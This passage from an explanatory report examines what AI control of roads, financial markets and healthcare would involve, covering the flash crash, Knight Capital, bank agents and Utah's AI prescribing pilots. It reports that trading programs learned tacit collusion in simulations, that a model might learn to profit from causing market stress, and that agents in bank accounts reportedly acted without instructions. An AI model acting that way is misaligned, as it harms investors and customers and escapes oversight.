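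A central controller could send 500 drivers down each road. Half would take 60 minutes and half would take 30, an average of 45. Nobody's trip would be longer than before, and the average trip would be a quarter shorter. But the controller would have to choose who got the fast road each morning.

A toll can produce the same division without anyone controlling the cars. If the toll on the short road equals the value of 30 minutes of a driver's time, the two roads become equally attractive when each carries half the traffic. Drivers still choose their route, although richer drivers will more often pay for the faster trip. A city can therefore get some of the benefits of coordination by setting tolls and leaving driving decisions to the cars and the people in them. An AI that set those tolls would have considerable power, but the city could check and reverse a list of tolls more easily than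 thousands of separate commands to cars.

Local control also limits the damage when central control fails. Most modern airliners carry a device that detects a nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend, without help from the ground. In July 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told one crew to descend while its device told it to climb. That crew followed the controller. The other crew followed its own device and also descended, and the collision killed 71 people. International rules now make it clear that crews should follow the device.

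A road system run by AI would need the same kind of rule, settled in advance. A car should be able to clear an intersection where the signals are out, even if its support desk does not answer, and to refuse a central instruction to drive into a crowd. Signals should switch to a safe fixed plan when they lose contact with the central system. These arrangements cost money and reduce efficiency somewhat, because a local system will sometimes ignore a correct order. They also make the road system harder to seize, since taking over the central computer does not automatically give control of every car and junction.

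Separate ownership currently helps keep transport systems apart. Cities own most traffic signals, governments or companies own the toll roads, robotaxi companies own their fleets, and national authorities usually run air traffic control. An AI would need contracts or laws joining these systems before it could run them all. However, a single supplier could still provide the AI for many of them one contract at a time, without any city council voting on whether the same AI should run the country's transport.

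## What would it take for AI to run financial markets?

Software already does more of the work in financial markets than on the roads. When a pension fund sells shares in New York or London, one program usually sells them to another, and no person looks at the individual trades until later, if at all. But trading is only part of what markets do, and people still make many of the other decisions.

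### Five jobs

Executing a trade means buying or selling what someone has already decided to buy or sell. A fund that sold a million shares at once would push the price down, so a program divides the order into small pieces and sells them over several hours. A market maker continually offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, so that other people can trade when they like. It earns the difference, called the spread, but risks holding shares that lose value. According to Aldridge's *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), by the late 2000s fast trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges and algorithmic trading had narrowed the spreads that investors pay.

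The other three jobs are choosing investments, granting credit, and moving deposits and payments, and software helps with these too. Index funds buy whatever is in the index, and lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades. By June 2025, BNY, a large American bank, had an AI agent that validated payment instructions but lacked broad access to company information, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*. In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and another British regulator, only 2% of the firms' uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions, though agents have improved a good deal since then.

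A general agent could combine these jobs. It might read a company's accounts, notice that customers are paying late, conclude that the shares are overpriced, write a program to sell them, and then cut the company's credit line. It would not have to be fast, because narrow software could execute the trades. But financial firms keep some of these jobs apart on purpose. A bank does not let its traders see its lending department's confidential files, because a trader who knew that a borrower was about to default could profit at other investors' expense. A bank that gave both jobs to one agent would have to build the same barrier inside the agent.

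More intelligent traders would not necessarily make a better market. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which simulated traders bid at random but could not trade at a loss. Their market allocated goods almost as efficiently as one with human traders, which suggests that much of a market's performance comes from its rules.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two American regulators that oversee futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

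Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and there were fewer buyers than usual. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

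High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade many times a second, bought some of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand, so at 2:41 they began to sell. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. For 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts back and forth but added only about 200 to their holdings. Unfilled buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. The E-Mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

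At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. More buyers appeared, and the price soon began to recover.

Individual shares were still in trouble because many market makers had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for errors. Each pause was sensible, but so many firms withdrew that some shares had no real buyers left. The only remaining offers were placeholders, which market makers post far from the real price to meet their duty to quote a price, so some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Baidu's robotaxis created the same problem when they stopped together in Wuhan.

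In May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). It closed down 348 points. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 p.m. levels.

Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the futures regulator, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that the crash had no single culprit. Aldridge cites research which found that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but did not trigger it. The design of the sale clearly mattered, though. The same fund company had once made a similar sale by combining manual trading with programs that considered price and time. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

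### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital made trades that cost it more than $460 million. The SEC (2013), the regulator for shares, traced the failure to an old function in Knight's router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. Knight no longer intended to use the function but hadn't removed it, and had broken it in 2005 by moving some code. Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July 2012, and when the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders activated the broken function.

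The router could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It sent over 4 million orders when it had only 212 to fill. Knight traded 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those coming in. It paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

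A general agent might have prevented both failures. If the fund company had told an agent to sell without driving down the price, the agent could have slowed down when buyers disappeared, and one at Knight could have read the emails. But investigators could trace each failure to a particular instruction or piece of code. If an agent sold because of how it interpreted a thousand news stories, they might find nothing as specific to fix.

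### Funds that sell together

Similar models could turn a small fall in price into a large one. Suppose five funds buy the same share at $100 and use the same investment software, which sells everything once the price is $5 below what the fund paid. If bad news takes the price down to $95, all five funds sell. If each sale lowers the price by another $2, the share ends up at $85.

| Fund | Price it paid | Price at which it sells | Price after its sale |
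|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $95 | $93 |
| B | $98 | $93 | $91 |
| C | $96 | $91 | $89 |
| D | $94 | $89 | $87 |
| E | $92 | $87 | $85 |

The news lowered the price by $5 and the funds' selling lowered it by another $10. If fund B had used a different rule and kept its shares, the price would have stopped at $93.

In a real market, bargain hunters would buy some of those shares, but there may not be enough of them. In the 13 minutes before the low point of the flash crash, investors trading for longer-term reasons bought about 50,000 E-Minis, roughly ten times the usual amount, but other investors of this kind sold more than 80,000.

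General agents could behave like the five funds without following an identical rule, because agents that used the same underlying model and read the same news might reach the same conclusion. An update from the model's supplier could then change the conclusions of agents at hundreds of funds overnight. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the main economies, warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing more alike. It also warned about firms' reliance on a few technology suppliers, which rules on critical suppliers address. In October 2025 it reported that regulators' monitoring of AI in finance was still at an early stage.

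Some experimental evidence suggests that AI could instead reduce herding. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a study from the US Federal Reserve, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in place of people in classic experiments that test whether investors trust their own information or follow the crowd. The models relied mainly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people, so AI advice might produce fewer bubbles. However, the models could be induced to herd when guided to maximise profit, which is roughly what a fund would tell its agent to do. Liu, in slides of the same title discussing the study, notes that theory does not settle the direction of the effect either, because AI might have less human bias or might reproduce it.

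The five funds all sold because each independently followed the same rule. This also differs from herding, in which traders copy one another. An AI that ignores the crowd is still dangerous in this way if other traders use the same AI.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs might also learn not to compete. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 will be worth $112 tomorrow. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys 4,000, the price reaches $108 and each makes $16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price reaches $106 and each makes $18,000.

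Both traders make more money if they both hold back, but each has a reason to cheat. If one buys 4,000 shares while the other buys 3,000, the first makes $20,000 and the second makes $15,000. Human traders might secretly agree to hold back, which competition authorities could punish. Other investors lose when the traders hold back because the price stays further from the share's real value.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether programs could reach this outcome without an agreement. They simulated a market with a few informed traders, who know what an asset is worth, and noise traders, who buy and sell at random. Other investors respond only to the price, which a market maker sets after seeing the total orders. They then replaced the informed traders with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error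 learning.

Each program keeps a table of estimates, or Q-values, of how much each size of trade will earn in each situation. A situation consists of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. After every trade the program updates one entry:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit just made + ρ × highest Q in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much weight the program gives to later profits. At first the program often picks trades at random, but over time it increasingly picks the trade with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate and have no information about who their rivals are.

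The trading programs still earned more than competing traders would, in a wide range of simulated markets. When there was little noise and plenty of trading by investors who respond only to price, the price showed whether someone had traded heavily. The programs settled on small trades but switched to large ones after an unusually big price movement. The switch punished any program that had traded more heavily than the others, although nobody had instructed them to do this.

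In noisier markets the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learned. When a large trade lost a lot of money through bad luck, as sometimes happened, the program lowered its estimate of that trade's value and stopped making it, so it never got the results that would have corrected the estimate. When a large trade did well by luck, the program kept making it until experience corrected the estimate. Dou and colleagues call the punishing behaviour "artificial intelligence" and the flawed learning "artificial stupidity". In both cases the market became less liquid, meaning harder to trade in without moving the price, and prices reflected the value of assets less accurately.

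Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper rules out agreement and intent. He has a point about the word, and Dou and colleagues concede that some earlier research would not count the flawed learning as collusion. But investors lose money whether or not it is called collusion. Competition law applies mainly to communication or shared intent, so it may not cover programs that have neither.

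So far, the finding comes only from a simulation. Dou and colleagues were revising the working paper for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025. Its programs are much simpler than agents built on language models, and collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew. Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank conference, says limited data makes the question hard to study in real markets.

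In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, raised the possibility that a trading model could learn that it profits from market stress and act to make such stress more likely.

### Agents with customers' passwords

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that AI agents were operating inside customers' accounts at large American banks (Mills, 2026). Customers had generally let them in by sharing their passwords. According to unnamed sources, some agents contacted call centres or appeared to act without instructions, and many banks could not tell whether a customer had directed an agent's actions.

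The next day Mills (2026), in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"*, reported that the banks were working out how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large AI-related attack. Banks have to plan for disasters, so this doesn't show that they expect one. The banks also said they had seen no rogue agents and no hack that affected customers' money. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* likewise cautions that the reports do not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or losses.

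Agents could also cause trouble by doing what their customers want. American checking accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while other accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. Someone with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year but could earn $400 at 4%. Many people never get round to moving the money, but an agent could do it in seconds.

The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026) gives figures from a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on this money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings.

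A bank lends out most of its deposits, often for years, so it cannot return them all at once. If many AI agents withdrew their users' deposits in response to the same better rate or alarming headline, the bank might have to sell assets at a loss to repay them. Bank runs can already happen quickly without agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank, an American lender, withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

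JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley now restrict outside agents. Their safety concerns are reasonable, but the restrictions also protect a cheap source of funding. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says banks should let customers grant, limit and revoke an agent's access. Many banks are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see a balance but not move money. That would slow a bank run, but a million agents could still advise their users to withdraw their money on the same morning.

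### Faster crises and a market of many agents

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that AI could compress a crisis that once took days or weeks into minutes or hours. When trouble starts, each bank or fund must choose whether to stay in the market or get out. Staying can be profitable if others stay, but if they are about to leave, the first one out loses least. AI systems would make this choice quickly, partly by predicting what other AI systems will do, and if they all expected a run they would start one. Danielsson accepts that the same speed could calm a market if the systems decided to stay. His argument is theoretical, but a crisis that fast would be difficult for central banks, which have often arranged rescues over a weekend. He suggests that they prepare emergency lending that starts automatically.

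These agents need not belong to one system. In *The gathering swarm*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Gharbawi argues that AGI may arise from many specialised agents interacting. He compares them to ants, which build complex nests without a central plan, and points to AI agents that have developed collective behaviour nobody programmed. Regulators might not notice such an intelligence forming, because they would be testing each agent separately. If it caused harm, there might be no single firm to hold responsible. The blog publishes staff members' own views, not the Bank's.

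Gharbawi admits that his examples lack the agency and intention that general intelligence needs, and he reports critics' doubts that separate agents could maintain coherent goals. His case that AGI will emerge this way is therefore weak, but his warning about testing does not depend on it. During the flash crash, each firm's automatic pause worked as intended, and testing any single firm's system would not have shown what happened when many paused together.

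He also argues that a network of agents would be robust because some could compensate when others failed. This would be true if the agents had different models and different information. The five funds in the table had separate owners and money, but none compensated for the others.

### Trading halts, order limits and kill switches

Markets have several safeguards, most of them designed for narrow software. The broadest is the market-wide trading halt, or circuit breaker. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The thresholds were higher in 2010, and that year's flash crash did not trigger them. Regulators responded with five-minute pauses for any share whose price moved 10% in five minutes, and later replaced these with limits on how far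 a share's price can move.

A halt gives people time to find errors and gives buyers time to return. It would interrupt the five funds' selling, but the selling would resume afterwards unless somebody changed the rule or bought the shares. A halt can also backfire if traders see it coming, and agents would be better at anticipating one than people are. In January 2016 China introduced a halt that closed its stock market after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and officials then dropped the measure. Critics said investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them.

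Pre-trade limits stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. American rules require brokers to have controls against mistaken orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. A working limit would have caught Knight's orders early. It might well have let the flash crash order through, because the fund company intended the sale, which was meant to protect shares it owned.

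A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. It works well against one runaway program if somebody uses it in time, but it does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have owned whatever it had already bought. If many firms used their kill switches together, they could remove the buyers that a falling market needs. An agent with access to other accounts might also keep trading where the switch does not reach.

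Some economists would slow the market with batch auctions, in which an exchange collects all the orders that arrive within a short interval and fills them at one price. This removes some of the advantage of being a microsecond faster, but prices also take longer to reflect new information. When Taiwan replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020, trading and pricing improved for small and medium-sized companies, according to research that Aldridge cites.

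None of these safeguards would detect the restrained trading that Dou and colleagues found. The safeguards respond to large price movements, bad orders or excessive speed, while programs that trade with restraint send ordinary orders and move prices less. A regulator would have to compare profits and prices over a long period to notice the pattern. Trading halts also don't apply to bank deposits, so banks have had to control agents' access to accounts themselves.

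### Running a market without owning it

An AI could run all of these markets without owning any shares. When a fund's agent invests people's savings, the savers keep the gains, bear the losses and can usually withdraw their money. As the law stands, an AI cannot own property, so a person or a company would have to hold any assets for it. A few people could also use an AI to acquire assets, which they would own in the ordinary way.

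But whoever manages an asset can have some of an owner's power. Fund managers already vote at company meetings on behalf of savers whose shares they hold, and an AI agent that cast those votes for enough funds could help choose the directors of most large companies. An agent that granted credit could decide which businesses survived. Savers might still legally own their assets while losing influence over the economy.

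Markets could also come to depend on an AI that owned no assets. During the flash crash, some firms switched off their programs and went back to trading by hand, but trading volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could keep up with only some of the shares. Those firms still employed people who knew how to set a price, but might no longer do so after another twenty years of automated market making.

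## What would it take for AI to run healthcare?

Software can trade shares without any physical work, but hospitals have to examine, wash, feed and operate on people. An AI could take over some of healthcare through software alone. For the rest, it would need either capable robots or people willing to follow its instructions.

### Six jobs

| Job | Who decides at the end of 2026 | What a general system would need to decide alone |
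|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A doctor or other clinician, sometimes with software that flags abnormal scans | A way to examine the patient, and trials on patients showing that it does at least as well |
| Prescribing | A licensed clinician, with small exceptions in Utah | Complete records, a way to notice side effects, and legal permission |
| Triage, or choosing whom to treat first | Usually a nurse, using a standard scale | Reliable measurements, and a way to spot a quiet patient who is getting worse |
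| Scheduling beds and operating theatres | Managers, nurses and surgeons, often with scheduling software | Live data on beds and staff, and a rule for whose need comes first |
| Approving insurance claims | The insurer, sometimes after an AI has reviewed the request | Precise coverage rules, a quick appeal, and an owner who earns nothing extra by refusing |
| Hands-on care | Nurses, carers, therapists and surgeons | Robots that can safely lift, wash, inject and operate on people |

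A general agent could combine several of these jobs. It might diagnose pneumonia, order the antibiotic, reserve a bed and ask the insurer to pay. Now a different person handles each step, which is slow, but a pharmacist sometimes catches a doctor's mistake. If one agent did all four, a wrong diagnosis could pass through every step without anyone questioning it.

### Written cases and real patients

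AI models do very well on written medical cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

But whoever writes a case has already done much of the work by questioning the patient, examining them and choosing which facts to include. A real patient may forget to mention a medicine, or mention chest pain only as they are leaving.

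*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on walk-in patients in Nairobi. It compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians in each clinic to use a tool called AI Consult. The clinicians were clinical officers, who study for three years and then spend a year as interns.

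Whenever a clinician finished part of a patient's record, the software sent the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returned a colour. Green meant no concern. Yellow came with advice the clinician could open or ignore. Red produced a warning the clinician had to read before continuing, but they could still leave the decision unchanged.

A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. Penda found no case where the AI's advice caused harm.

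The effect on patients' health is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, and chance could explain the difference. Only about 39% of patients answered the calls. The doctors on the panel rated written records, so part of the improvement may have been better note-taking. OpenAI funded the study, selected those doctors and took part in the analysis.

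Good advice alone changed little in the first month, when clinicians who saw the red warnings left the problems uncorrected almost as often as colleagues who never saw them. After Penda coached its staff and told each clinician how they compared with their peers, clinicians acted on more of the warnings. They also seem to have learned from the tool, because the share of visits that set off a red warning fell from 45% to 35%.

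A larger trial tested AI in cancer screening, although the software was narrow. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Scans it scored as low-risk went to one radiologist and high-risk ones went to two, whereas two normally read every scan. The radiologists found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. According to the final results, published in January 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 without AI. The difference could be chance, but the results showed that the new method was no worse. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

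Patients are also using general models directly. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a US trial run through Google's health app from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared agents designed to prepare people for a doctor's appointment with a chatbot given minimal instructions. A doctor still made the diagnosis, so even a large benefit would mean only that patients arrived better prepared.

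None of these trials let a general model treat patients alone. A trial that did would also have to choose what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that researchers can more easily attribute a change in a narrow measure to a model than a change in a more important one, such as the death rate, which has many other causes.

### Utah's prescription pilots

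Utah has begun letting AI renew prescriptions for long-term conditions, under an agreement with the company Doctronic that the state announced in January 2026. State and federal laws do not allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its own requirements, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, signalled that it would not intervene.

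In Utah, a patient pays $4 and answers an AI's questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then either recommends renewing the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the AI can handle renewals for 190 common drugs. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

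The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after it is sent, and in the third, doctors check only a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* found the pilot still in its first phase after seven months, although early headlines had described an AI prescribing without doctors.

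According to results the state published for the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72 of every 100 requests. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of those recommendations and wanted more information about the other six or so. The AI referred the remaining 28 requests to a doctor, and doctors considered about nine of those referrals overly cautious.

These results are encouraging but weak. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions, although Utah has started an independent evaluation. Doctors also disagree among themselves, and slides from the State of Utah report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Agreement shows that the AI decides much as doctors do, but not that patients stay healthier. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence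 of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had also found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit by tricking the system.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after it was made. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They added that the AI would have to prove consistently safe before they reduced this review, and that doctors would still check a random sample of renewals in the final phase.

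Utah has since removed two drugs from the list and tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. Doctors must now review 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, and the state must approve the move to the next phase. Even 250 is a small sample for detecting rare harm. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

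A second company, Nolla Health, has gone further. Since 5 October 2026, its AI has written first prescriptions for acne after scanning a patient's face, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). It can choose from only eight creams, gels and similar treatments. Doctors approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 400 weekly. After that, they check at least 10% each month. To move to the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a rule that requires it to stop, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

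Acne cream is a sensible place to start because a mistake usually causes only red or peeling skin. But Nolla's AI diagnoses the patient and chooses a treatment, while Doctronic's only renews prescriptions that a doctor wrote. The state went from allowing renewals to allowing first prescriptions in less than a year, before it had published strong evidence that the renewals helped patients.

### AI in insurance approval

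American insurers often require doctors to get their approval before giving a treatment, which is called prior authorisation. Some private insurers have used predictive software in these decisions for years. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs claimed that more than 90% of one insurer's appealed denials were reversed. That figure is alarming if true, but the error rate for all denials could be much lower, because people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case.

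Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when it began a six-year test called WISeR in six states. Six companies use AI to review requests for services that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds.

Officials had reason to be suspicious of spending on skin substitutes, because Medicare's average spending each time it paid for one rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Officials say the AI cannot refuse payment by itself, because a licensed clinician must recommend any refusal. Critics cited in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reply that busy clinicians tend to defer to a computer's recommendation,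 a habit called automation bias.

The bigger dispute is over how Medicare pays the companies. They get a share of what it saves when they deny a claim, although it can penalise them for bad decisions or a high rate of appeals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records of the programme. The records include a warning from Medicare's actuary that companies keeping up to 25% of the savings had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme.

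WISeR has reduced treatment. Health researchers Neprash and Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country before and after the program began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that, relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% over the first six months and the other affected services fell by 19.5%. Neprash said they could not tell from the study whether the care that patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

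The patients' doctors thought some of it was necessary. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a decision on an injection. The company refused it, and approval took another four weeks. Within the first three months, Medicare also asked at least four of the six companies to explain problems or submit plans to correct them. The AI, a broken website or a clinician could have caused any one delay, so these complaints do not measure the AI's accuracy.

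A more accurate AI would not necessarily help patients like Edgerly. Even if it correctly predicted that an injection had a 40% chance of relieving a patient's pain, someone would still have to decide whether that chance was high enough to justify paying for the injection. A company that earned money from refusals would have a reason to say no.

### Three patients and one bed

The same problem arises when a hospital allocates beds. Suppose a ward has one monitored bed free and three patients who need it. An AI has correctly predicted how long each patient will stay and what will happen to them each day they wait.

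| Patient | Days needed in the bed | Added risk of death per day of waiting | Added cost per day of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the emergency department with pneumonia | 6 | 2 percentage points | $400 |
| B, in the emergency department after a minor heart problem | 1 | 0.1 points | $400 |
| C, well enough to leave intensive care | 3 | 0.2 points | $3,000 |

The AI can admit them in any order. If it admits B, then C, then A, C waits one day and A waits four. This gives the shortest total wait, but A's risk of death rises by 8 percentage points. The table shows the best order for each of three goals.

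| Goal | Order of admission | Total days of waiting | Added deaths per 1,000 such groups | Added cost per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | A, B, C | 13 | 20 | $23,400 |
| Least waiting | B, C, A | 5 | 82 | $4,600 |
| Lowest cost | C, B, A | 7 | 83 | $2,800 |

The same system, making the same predictions, would give a hospital bed to a different patient under each goal. Better predictions would make it better at pursuing any goal, including a bad one.

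A hospital could ask the AI to balance the goals, but then somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. Compared with the order that minimises waiting, the order that minimises deaths costs another $18.8 million per 1,000 groups and prevents 62 deaths. That is about $300,000 for each death prevented, plus 129 extra days of waiting spread among the patients. Most people would probably accept that price, but they might not accept ten times as much, and medical data can't determine the limit.

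The goal of minimising deaths also leaves open which deaths count. If it covers only these three patients, A goes first. But C is in an intensive-care bed, and if someone in the emergency department will die without that bed, C should go first. If the AI counts only deaths inside the hospital, it can improve its results by sending dying patients home. A hospital that left such details to the AI would hand it part of the decision about whose life comes first, as the city did when it let an AI trade pedestrians' time against drivers'.

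### Hands, consent and liability

Physical work is the hardest part to hand over. A doctor diagnosing stomach pain presses on the abdomen and watches the patient's face. To prevent pressure sores, nurses turn patients who cannot move, and while doing so they often notice that someone has become confused. Robots would have to do all this safely with frail people who move unpredictably.

However, an AI could run a clinic without robots if people did the physical work. A nurse could wear a camera, press on the patient where the AI told them to and give whatever injection it ordered. Penda's clinical officers already combine their own examinations with advice from a model. If a clinic trained its officers less because the AI knew more, they would eventually be unable to tell when the AI was wrong.

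Consent is another obstacle, because patients have the right to understand a treatment and its alternatives, and to refuse it. An AI could explain an operation in the patient's own language, at any hour and for as long as the patient needed. But an AI that also had to free beds might make going home sound slightly better than it is. And when patients are unconscious or too confused to choose, the decision usually falls to relatives and doctors, who can be held accountable for it.

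JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that licensing laws are generally written for human prescribers. A doctor who harms patients can lose a licence and a career, but there is no equivalent penalty for software. Utah therefore puts a licensed doctor's name on every prescription and requires the company to insure itself or buy malpractice cover, and patients can still sue.

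This gives an injured patient someone to hold responsible, but that doctor may never have seen the prescription. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, argues that Doctronic's contract is unclear about the company's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also warns that a company may substantially change an AI after approval without facing the same scrutiny. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, has proposed licensing the AI itself.

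The legal obstacles could disappear much faster than the physical ones. Utah set aside its prescribing rules by signing an agreement with one company, and other states have similar programmes. Hospitals would also need robots that can do physical work such as turning a patient in bed, which a legal agreement can't provide.

### The cost of keeping AI out

Refusing to let AI make medical decisions can also lead to deaths. Matt Pavelle, who co-founded Doctronic, says that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from obstacles to getting it. If that share applies to the deaths, these obstacles cause 37,500 a year. Pavelle sells a product that addresses the problem, and his 30% includes people who cannot afford their drugs, whom an automatic renewal would not help much. Still, if even a small part of his figure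 is right, a long delay in approving a safe system could lead to more deaths than the system's mistakes would.

The shortage of doctors strengthens this argument. American medical schools and teaching hospitals project a national shortfall of up to 86,000 physicians, according to Medical Economics (2026). For someone who would otherwise wait months, an AI somewhat worse than a good doctor might still be much better than no care.

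Requiring a person to approve each decision may not solve the problem either. The doctors in Goh's study did little better with GPT-4 than without it, although GPT-4 alone outperformed them, and Penda's clinicians at first ignored many AI warnings that its reviewers considered sound. Where an AI has better judgment, a person who overrules it will sometimes make the patient worse off.

The best evidence from patients so far supports AI as an adviser. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone while clinicians kept the decision, so a hospital can get much of the benefit without handing over control. Letting the AI decide alone also adds the risk of a common-cause failure, like the one that stopped Baidu's robotaxis. A faulty update to a widely used model could cause the same mistake in thousands of clinics at once. Patients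 could lose their care altogether if clinicians had lost the skill to work without the AI, or if a cyberattack cut it off, as the 2024 attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare cut off payments.

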